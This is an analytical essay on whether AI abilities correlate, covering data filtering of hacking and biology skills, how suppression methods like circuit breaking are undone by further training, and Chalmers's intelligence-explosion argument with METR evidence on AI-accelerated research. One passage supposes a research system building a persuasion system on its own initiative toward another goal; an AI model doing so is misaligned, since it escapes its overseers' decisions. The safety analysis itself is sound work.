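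DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. Its input is a protein's amino acid sequence and similar sequences from other organisms. If two places in the chain tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch when the protein folds. AlphaFold uses such clues to predict each atom's position and estimate how reliable the prediction is. A person who could do this would surely know a lot of chemistry and could discuss what the protein is for. AlphaFold cannot discuss the protein, because it has no way to take in a question or produce an answer.

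The method used to build specialised systems can be more general than the systems themselves. DeepMind used one training procedure for AlphaZero to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. A better procedure would have improved all three networks. Skill at building specialised systems can therefore be quite general.

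Including specialists like these in a benchmark study would change the correlations it finds. Suppose 100 general-purpose models take a test of chess and a test of protein structure. Each model gets the same score on both tests, with 20 models at each of the scores 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, so the two tests correlate perfectly. Adding Stockfish, which scores 100 for chess and 0 for proteins, and AlphaFold, which scores 0 for chess and 100 for proteins, lowers the correlation to 0.61. If the study had only five general-purpose models, one at each score, adding the same two systems would lower it to −0.52.

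The result also depends on how researchers score a test that a system cannot take. If they leave AlphaFold's chess score blank, as a psychologist might when a blind person cannot take a picture test, both specialists drop out of the calculation and the correlation stays at 1. A blank makes sense for estimating how abilities vary among systems that have them. But zero is the right score for judging whether great skill at one task is evidence of skill at another, because AlphaFold has no ability at chess.

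### Trimming one skill from a general model

A system with no access to language obviously cannot write, but it is less clear whether a developer can remove one skill from a model that learned all its skills together, from mixed material and using the same weights.

In 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to separate hacking ability from general programming ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model whose weights it intended to publish. Anyone can modify such a model, and its developer cannot recall it, so Moonshot wanted to make it less useful for cyberattacks. According to the Indian Express article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking-related material from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general programming.

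Moonshot then measured the effect with a test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version that had kept the hacking material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

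Critics of the general factor can point out that Moonshot deliberately lowered a model's ability to exploit software flaws just by changing the training data. The released model failed at 19 percent of tasks, twice the 9.5 percent for the version trained without the change. Defenders can answer that the released model acquired most of the skill anyway. It gained 48 points over Kimi K3, about five-sixths of the 57 points it would have gained without the change. Exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, guessing how it might fail and testing the guess, which programmers also do when they fix ordinary bugs.

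Maier reports that hacking skill had risen steadily as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training, and that the company traced the rise to security material in the text and tasks. The comparison suggests that this material was a fairly small part of the cause. But the filter may have missed some of it, and K3.1 Pro was built by training Kimi K3 further, so it kept any hacking skill Kimi K3 already had. A stricter experiment would train a model from the beginning without such material and also compare the two versions at ordinary programming, because a filter that lowered hacking and programming scores equally would have weakened the model without separating the two skills.

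Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than its American rivals. In a joint British and American evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap. A model trained this way learns only what the answers contain, so a company could unintentionally produce a model with uneven abilities.

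However, Kimi K3's general weakness could explain some of the gap. ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, reported that Kimi K3 scored 60 percent on its ARC-AGI-2 test. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, scored 92.5 percent. A model that far behind on puzzles would probably be behind at hacking too, whatever its training data.

### Leaving out hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran an experiment closer to the stricter one, with dangerous biology in place of hacking. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, they discarded every document containing two or more words from a list of technical terms, such as "pathogen", which removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. They repeated some of the remaining text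 so that this model trained on as much text as the unfiltered model.

The researchers tested the models with questions about topics such as virology and genetic engineering, which experts had written as harmless proxies for knowledge of biological weapons. Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent on this one, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version, in which the model never sees the options together and they measure the probability it assigns to each one.

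The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Yet they showed no noticeable loss on 53 subjects other than biology, virology and medical genomics, on common sense about physical objects, or on reading comprehension. Unlike with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the targeted capacity fell to chance level without a noticeable decline in the others.

The filtered models also resisted learning the missing biology through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it. That is over ten times as much as models could withstand when developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. One of those later methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the network's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. It soon stopped working when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Suppression apparently leaves the knowledge in the network, where further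 training can recover it, while a filtered model has to learn the material from scratch.

But the filtered models did well once they could read a passage containing the answer, so they had lost the facts but kept the ability to use them. This probably explains much of the difference from Moonshot's result. A virology quiz measures what a model remembers, while Moonshot's hacking test was more like an open-book exam because the model had the source code. Developers can separate knowledge of one subject from knowledge of another fairly cleanly. A skill that consists mostly of general reading, reasoning and programming is much harder to remove, since the model needs those abilities for other tasks.

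Dangerous biology is also easier to filter out because it has its own vocabulary, so a list of words was enough to find most of it. A word list would not work for persuasion, because advertisements, novels, court judgments and family quarrels all contain material that teaches it, and a developer who removed them all would have little text left. The models in this experiment were small, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained.

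### Whether practice at mathematics helps with anything else

Whether developers can separate capacities also depends on how training one capacity affects the others. If training in mathematics makes a model better at everything, as one would expect from mutualism, a developer who cares only about mathematics will still end up with a broadly better model. The developer will end up with a specialist if that training damages other abilities.

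Both can happen, according to Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They took one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained copies of it in different ways on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitation (engineers call this supervised fine-tuning), reproducing correct solutions that a larger model had written. Another wrote its own solutions and learned by reinforcement learning. These are the average scores in percent, recalculated from the individual tests:

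| Four tests of each kind | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28 | 50 | 54 |
| Other reasoning | 30 | 45 | 51 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 46 | 21 | 53 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation improved mathematics by similar amounts but had opposite effects on other tasks. For each point gained in mathematics, the model trained by reinforcement also gained about 0.3 of a point on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation. The model trained by imitation lost more than a point on those tasks, and its score for following instructions fell from 69 to 42 percent. Its programming score fell from 30 to 22 percent, while that of the model trained by reinforcement rose to 41.

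The middle row overstates the benefit of imitation, because most of the improvement came from one planning test, on which the original model scored 11 percent and both trained copies scored above 65. Such a large jump with both methods suggests that the original model could not put its answers in the required form and that either kind of training fixed this. Without that test, the average for other reasoning rose from 37 percent to 38 after imitation and to 46 after reinforcement learning.

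Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 reasoning models released by other developers. Again, the models trained by reinforcement carried their gains in mathematics over to other tasks more reliably, whatever their size. The researchers think imitation does harm because it pulls the network further from its original state, but their measurements only partly support this. Imitation did change the model's word-by-word predictions more than reinforcement did. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift in internal activity was almost the same for the two copies in the table (38 and 37 on the researchers' scale), although one copy's scores halved and the other's rose. A third copy, which imitated solutions written without lengthy reasoning, shifted three times as far, yet its scores fell less.

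*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report from Moonshot, describes much the same contrast between images and text. Reinforcement learning on visual tasks also raised the model's scores on two written tests, one of broad knowledge and one of postgraduate science. At the imitation stage, however, adding human-designed visual examples made the model generalise less well than using text alone. The agreement matters because the model, the company and the pair of abilities were all different.

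Transfer therefore depends on the training method as well as the abilities involved. A developer could quite easily make a lopsided model by training it to imitate solutions of a single kind. Reinforcement learning seems more likely to improve other abilities too, at least those the model already has to some degree. Language models now get far more reinforcement learning than they did a few years ago. If these results hold for larger models, that change should strengthen the correlations among their abilities.

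### General models doing specialists' work

Evidence from the past year favours the view that abilities also go together in AI systems. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that users of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, praise its help with difficult proofs. One user said it finished a mathematical project after they had spent two months working on it with Claude Opus 5.5, another general model. GPT-6.2 Astra also writes programs and operates a computer. Someone who knew only the history of chess engines might have expected such mathematical help only from a machine built only for mathematics.

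A general model's success at mathematics does not by itself show that it is good at anything else. Gary Marcus (2026) made this point in August in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, when OpenAI was still testing the first Astra model internally. He argued that people who concluded from its mathematical results that it must be good at everything were committing the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. He also thought mathematics was a special case, because its answers are easy to check and developers can generate as many practice problems as they like.

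The objection to the inference is sound, but Astra turned out to be good at some quite different things. After its release as GPT-6 Astra in September, people had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, slice cucumbers and drive a car round a car park. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* recounts that it briefly ranked first on a benchmark for controlling robots, ahead of models that companies and institutes had built for that purpose. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps, but needed separate robot software to carry them out. Astra can specify the gripper's movements itself.

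This still doesn't show that Astra's skill at mathematics made it better at robotics. OpenAI had also made Astra much better at 3D modelling and at operating a computer, and those abilities may have helped more. Specialised robot models also keep two advantages over Astra, which stops for seconds at a time to think about its next movement and is too large to run on board a robot. Increasing general parameters such as model size and reasoning time improves performance at most tasks, but it makes a model slower at tasks such as catching a falling cup.

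### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with one test setup and 70.3 percent with another, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz.

The setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, an adapter for OpenAI's models, keeps the model's earlier reasoning between steps and condenses it when it grows long. The earlier GPT-6 Astra gained even more from the adapter, rising from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even with its reasoning setting off. That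 is 34 points higher than its score in the standard setup with the setting at maximum.

The games and the weights were the same both times, so the gap between 100 and 70.3 reflects the memory around the model, not a difference between two of the model's abilities. Improving that memory raises the score by about 30 points without any new training. Better memory should also help with most other long tasks, so in this case a change outside the network probably acts more like a general parameter than a specialisation.

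Comparing models gives better evidence of uneven ability. In the ARC Prize results, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 have similar scores on the two older tests, which use still puzzles. Both score 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and on ARC-AGI-2 Inkling scores 82 percent and Sonnet 84. On ARC-AGI-3, which uses games, Inkling scores 2.6 percent and Sonnet 72.4. Some of this difference could come from the setup, because the list mixes results from the standard setup and the adapter. But it is large enough to suggest that skill at still puzzles poorly predicts skill at exploring, even between tests that one organisation designed as a series.

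Users also describe GPT-6.2 Astra as uneven. Mowshowitz collected reactions from people who found it superb at hard mathematics but bad at working out what they wanted it to do. At Every, a company that tries new models on its own work, nobody on the 30-person team switched to it, and the team thought its writing had got worse. Another user found it much clearer than Claude. These reactions are a weak basis for comparing models, but they concern qualities that benchmarks rarely measure. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize itself warned that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because closed and predictable games leave out much of what makes the real world difficult.

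### What developers could build and what they choose to build

Developers could build many narrow systems like AlphaFold. They could also train a language model that has no knowledge of virology, or one that does mathematics well but follows instructions badly. Machine capacities therefore don't have to rise together. But this tells us little about the next model from a large company, because its capacities will depend on what the company wants.

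Companies mostly want breadth. A general model can serve programmers, lawyers and schoolchildren after a single, very expensive training run, and an agent with one serious weakness may fail at the whole job, as the balanced-budget argument implies. But breadth takes deliberate work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the company ran reinforcement learning jointly across hundreds of domains and that the model improved in every one. One would expect this result if the company had simply trained the model for each domain, though defenders of a general factor will see it as evidence for their view.

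Developers also have reasons to separate capacities. A robot needs a small, fast model. A company that publishes its weights may want to leave out the capacities most useful to criminals, and governments may start to require this. In the same month that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find security flaws. If such rules spread, general models will differ more in what their developers have left out, and their abilities in hacking and biology will correlate less with their other abilities.

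How far developers separate capacities will depend on how much compute it takes and how much other ability the model loses. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1 percent of their training compute for filtering, and their models lost no noticeable ability outside biology. Hacking is harder to separate from other abilities. To bring K3.1 Pro back down to Kimi K3's 33 percent, Moonshot would probably have had to sacrifice much of the model's programming ability, which is one of the main things its customers want.

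## Whether the intelligence explosion argument needs the human evidence

AI systems could become far better than people at research, persuasion or war even if correlations among human abilities are no evidence about machines. Chalmers restated the intelligence explosion argument with two capacities in place of intelligence. *G* (not the psychologists' *g*) is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in it brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to build systems that have it. Programming ability might be such a capacity. *H* is another capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war. If *G* explodes, and enough *G* always brings a high level of *H*, then *H* will explode too.

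### How one capacity could bring another with it

Chalmers gives each system a positive number for its level of each capacity. He writes *G*′ for the highest level of *G* that a system could give to another system. Suppose people have a *G* of 100 and can build a system with a *G* of 110. That system's *G* is 1.1 times theirs, so if *G* is self-amplifying, its *G*′ is at least 1.1 times theirs too. It can therefore build a system with a *G* of at least 121, which can build one with a *G* of about 133. At this rate, a hundredfold increase in *G* takes 49 generations. If each generation doubled *G*, it would take seven.

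The argument has two premises.

1. *G* is self-amplifying, starting from people.
2. *G* tracks *H* among the systems that people and their successors build.

Conclusion: unless something intervenes, there will be systems whose *G* and *H* both far exceed human levels.

War, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop could prevent the explosion. The explosion in *G* follows from the first premise alone, so everything the argument implies about science or weapons depends on the second. Chalmers calls the ways the second premise could fail "correlation obstacles".

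### Strict and loose tracking

*G* strictly tracks *H* if, whenever one system has more *G* than another, its *H* is higher by at least the same ratio. Self-amplification requires *G* to strictly track *G*′. For *H*, Chalmers needs only loose tracking, which means that for any level of *H*, every system with enough *G* exceeds that level. The table shows three ways *H* might depend on *G*.

| *G* | *H* with strict tracking | *H* with loose tracking only | *H* with neither |
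|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 40 | 2 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 3 | 99 |

In the loose case, each extra point of *H* requires ten times as much *G*. *H* grows slowly, but a *G* above a million guarantees an *H* above 6, and a large enough *G* will take *H* past any level. In the last column, *H* also rises whenever *G* does, so the two correlate positively, but *H* never reaches 100 however large *G* becomes.

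A positive correlation among AI systems, however strong, is therefore not enough for the second premise, because a correlation can have exceptions, which loose tracking doesn't allow. If people's successors included a series of ever better AI researchers that could do nothing else, just as Stockfish can only play chess, the premise would be false for those successors as a whole, even if most other systems were good at everything. But the premise could be true even if *G* and *H* correlate negatively today, because *H* may fall at first as *G* rises, provided that it eventually climbs and stays high.

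### Where the human correlation would enter

The original argument uses intelligence as both *G* and *H*, so it needs no link between them. Once they are separate, one reason to accept the second premise is that people who are better at programming tend to be better at other intellectual work. That reason fails if the human correlation doesn't carry over to AI systems. The premise could still be true, because AI systems have general parameters of their own, such as training compute.

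Losing the human evidence weakens the argument less than it seems to, because that evidence never supported the premise very well. If programming and persuasion correlate at 0.3 among people, a typical figure for two mental tests, then people three standard deviations above average at programming will be, on average, 0.9 standard deviations above average at persuasion. If this relationship continued indefinitely, it would be enough for Chalmers's argument, since a system 33 standard deviations above average at programming would be expected to be about ten above at persuasion. But the human data stop at the best human programmers. Beyond them, persuasion might level off like the last column of the table, because even a perfect speaker can't persuade someone who refuses to listen. The argument would work with a weaker correlation than humans have, but only if that correlation held over a far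 wider range than any human study covers.

Chalmers returned to the argument in 2012, in a reply to 26 commentaries. In one of them, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred to use on machines. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. This answer is right if the measure covers a single capacity, but less convincing if it combines several. For example, if a system scores 1 for both programming and persuasion, tripling its programming score doubles its average without making it more persuasive.

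If *G* does not track *H* across all systems, Chalmers can keep the conclusion by restricting the argument to one type of system, or by letting a system that has *G* build a different system that has *H*.

### Keeping to one type of system

The argument only requires *G* to track *H* within some type of system, such as one with a particular architecture. It doesn't matter that chess engines lack language if nobody needs to build chess engines to reach superintelligence. But every member of the type must be able to build a better member of the same type. If a system's best successor belongs to another type, the guarantee about *H* does not extend past that system.

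The human evidence applies most directly to computer emulations of human brains. They would copy the shared design of our species, so abilities that correlate among people should correlate among emulations of those people. But the argument also needs emulations to improve themselves, and it is unclear how they would. Chalmers points out that emulating a brain more accurately does not make the emulation more intelligent beyond a certain point. Emulated scientists might work faster and discover how to modify their own brains, but each modification would take them further from the design that produced the correlation.

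General-purpose models trained on nearly everything are a more promising type for the argument. Their abilities correlate strongly, and companies already use them to help build their successors. But those successors may not stay general-purpose. An AI system that designs its successor may find that most of the training data contributes nothing to AI research. If it drops novels and accounts of family quarrels, the successor may be a better researcher but a worse persuader.

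This matters even if the general type could go on improving. Suppose that general systems improve by 20 percent per generation and specialised ones by 50 percent. The general systems need 38 generations for a thousandfold increase in *G*, while the specialised ones need only 18. Chalmers's conclusion still holds in principle, because the general systems eventually reach that level, but somebody has to keep paying to develop them. Companies may well do so because their customers want breadth, but then the rise in *H* depends on that demand and could end if the market changed.

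A defender also cannot rescue the argument by defining the type so that *G* and *H* must go together within it, for example as "systems that are excellent at both AI research and persuasion". The defender would then have to show that each such system can build a better one of the same kind, which is what the critics doubted. The type has to be something a designer can recognise and reproduce without already knowing how its capacities will turn out, such as a network of a certain design trained on a certain range of data.

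### Building a separate system for the missing capacity

Chalmers also suggests that *G* need only track *H*′, the capacity to create systems that have *H*. He gives the example of happiness. Skill at design probably doesn't make a system happy, but it is somewhat more plausible that a skilled designer could create happy systems.

Suppose a system called Researcher scores 100 for AI research and 5 for persuasion. Its owners want a system that can talk people into changing their electricity supplier. Researcher collects transcripts of sales calls, trains a network to predict which replies led customers to switch, and then has the network practise on volunteers, rewarding it for each one it persuades. The resulting system, Persuader, scores 90 for persuasion and 10 for AI research. Across these two systems the capacities correlate at −1, yet Persuader exists only because Researcher was so good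 at AI research. Persuader could not design its own successor, but it doesn't have to, because Researcher's successor can build a better Persuader.

People already build systems with abilities that they themselves lack. DeepMind's staff could not predict from a protein's sequence how it would fold, but they built AlphaFold, which can. I. J. Good's original argument was similar, since he expected people to build a machine that surpassed them.

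But skill at AI research may not be enough, as AlphaFold also shows. It learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and without them DeepMind's skill would have been much less useful. Researcher likewise needs data about *H*. There is plenty of data about persuasion, because people argue, advertise and plead in writing all the time. Nobody has fought a war between countries armed with AI, so there is much less data about how to win one.

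Researcher also needs feedback. A customer decides within minutes whether to switch supplier, so Persuader can practise thousands of times a day. It may take twenty years to find out whether a peace treaty holds. A very capable designer could build a simulation of the two countries, but training in it would help only if the simulation was accurate, and checking its accuracy would require the same slow evidence.

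Finally, this version of the argument requires someone to decide to build Persuader. If persuasion came automatically with skill at AI research, a company that wanted only a better researcher would also get a better persuader. Without that link, the dispute is about what designers choose rather than whether capacities correlate. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is a lack of motive or deliberate prevention.

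That obstacle may be weak if many developers have a system like Researcher. If 20 developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of deciding to build a powerful persuader, the chance that at least one would do it is about 88 percent. Researcher might also build Persuader on its own initiative, as a step towards some other goal. Still, a capacity that somebody has to add is easier to regulate than one that emerges without anyone intending it, and it may come later, after people have seen what the research system can do.

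### A bundle of capacities

The critic Alexander was answering said the intelligence explosion argument is much weaker if intelligence is a bundle of capacities rather than a single quantity. The reader who replied to Richardson by tracing the human general factor to the design of neurons thought the argument would be only slightly weaker and would still work.

Chalmers allows for something like a bundle. He notes that the argument needs only that *G* and *H* be jointly self-amplifying, so that high levels of both lead to significantly higher levels of each. Persuasion could contribute to AI research in this way. A persuasive system might raise money for computers or recruit talented engineers, and the resulting improved systems might be more persuasive still.

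How much weaker the bundle version is depends on how many capacities an outcome requires. Suppose each of four capacities has a 50 percent chance of reaching a superhuman level. If they always rise together, there is a 50 percent chance of getting all four and a 50 percent chance of getting none. If they are independent, the chance of getting all four falls to about 6 percent, but the chance of getting at least one rises to about 94 percent.

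A machine that takes over the world by outdoing people at everything is therefore much less likely if capacities are independent. A disaster that requires only one capacity, such as skill at designing viruses, could be more likely. The reader's "slightly" seems fair for dangers that require one capacity and too generous for those that require all of them. Real capacities are partly correlated, so the true figures lie between those for independence and those for perfect correlation.

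If *G* is a bundle of skills, the first premise is also harder to satisfy. AI research consists of many tasks, including writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. If nine-tenths of the work becomes almost instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only about ten times faster. An explosion in *G* therefore requires that none of the skills used in AI research lag far behind the others. So the question of correlation arises among the skills within *G* as well as between *G* and *H*.

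### Thorstad's objection

Chalmers's first premise relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. A relatively small difference in design capacity seemed to be enough for Turing to design a computer when an average person would design nothing important.

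The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the comparison confuses intelligence with design capacity. He writes that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such systems. He adds that restating the example in terms of design capacity alone doesn't fix it, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person.

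The objection defeats the example but not the argument about *G* and *H*, which does not rely on inferring design capacity from intelligence. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that a version without general intelligence may be possible. His criticism does show that defenders of such a version cannot infer from clever people that clever machines will design better machines. They need direct evidence that skill at AI research produces systems with more of that skill, by at least the same proportion each time.

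Thorstad mainly objects that nobody has shown this will continue. One success early in computing, when easy discoveries were still available, is little evidence about the hundredth generation. In most fields, ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chalmers himself had considered the possibility of shrinking gains. If a 10 percent improvement leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

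When the computer scientist Drew McDermott raised a similar worry in his commentary, Chalmers replied that his argument assumes steps of at least a fixed size, and that the real issue is whether the proportionality thesis holds for some class of systems. He thought his argument might largely depend on that thesis, and was disappointed that none of the commentators had examined it. He also repeated a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences. If we could train a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, who could train even better teachers, a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, partly because a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and partly because pupils have human brains. AI designers can replace the underlying system, which is the main reason to take the original argument more seriously than the parody.

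Some defenders answer doubts like Thorstad's by retreating to a weaker hypothesis. They argue that rapid progress is much better supported than the enormous, sustained growth he finds implausible, and would be nearly as worrying. But if growth is limited, the link between *G* and *H* has to be fairly tight, whereas even a very loose link is enough if growth is unlimited. Chalmers imagines a case in which a hundredfold increase in *H* requires a thousandfold increase in *G*. If *H* rises smoothly as a fixed power of *G* and growth stops when *G* has risen a hundredfold, *H* will have risen only 22-fold.

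The same defenders expect automated researchers to multiply by copying, much as a company would gain from duplicating its best engineer. A critic replied that a company staffed entirely by copies of one person would have all of that person's blind spots. Similarly, every copy of Researcher would be poor at persuasion. A thousand copies could build Persuader sooner, but only if their shared blind spots don't include anything needed to build it.

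### What current AI research shows about *G*

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the closest thing yet to a measurement of self-amplification. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz quotes their main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and thought that the use of AI in research probably explained most of it. It saw no significant bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, but was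 not confident that it had identified every bottleneck.

This is much better evidence for the first premise than Turing's computer was, because it concerns machines that help build other machines and comes after decades in which researchers could have used up the easy discoveries. It still covers only one part of a curve, so Thorstad's point about later generations stands. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the investigators found most informative.

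The acceleration came mainly from AI helping people, and less from fully autonomous work. METR therefore measured the *G* of people and AI working together, and the people may be supplying whatever the AI lacks. If AI does half of a research job instantly and is useless for the other half, the job takes half as long, which is about the acceleration METR found. So AI could double the speed of research even if its research skills were very uneven, and a system with such skills could not continue the research without people.

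Figures from OpenAI suggest somewhat uneven ability across tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded without help at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of tasks that involved launching them, and 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Some of the gap may exist only because the last kind of task is harder, for people as well as machines. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate also rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

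*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's other November publication, evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at programming. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it hard to apply reinforcement learning to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to appear.

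AI systems' failure to design useful tests bears on whether Researcher could build Persuader. A designer who wants to create a new capacity has to devise a test that shows whether a system is acquiring it. If AI systems remain poor at this while they improve at programming, *G* will not lead to *H*′ for capacities that are hard to measure. People could devise the tests for them, as they do now, and a count of the customers who switch would be an adequate test of selling electricity.

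METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks. Diplomacy, military strategy and most kinds of persuasion are not well specified, so the estimate does not show how quickly AI systems are improving at them. To find out, researchers would have to test successive models on those capacities directly, and compare models trained for them with models trained only for AI research.
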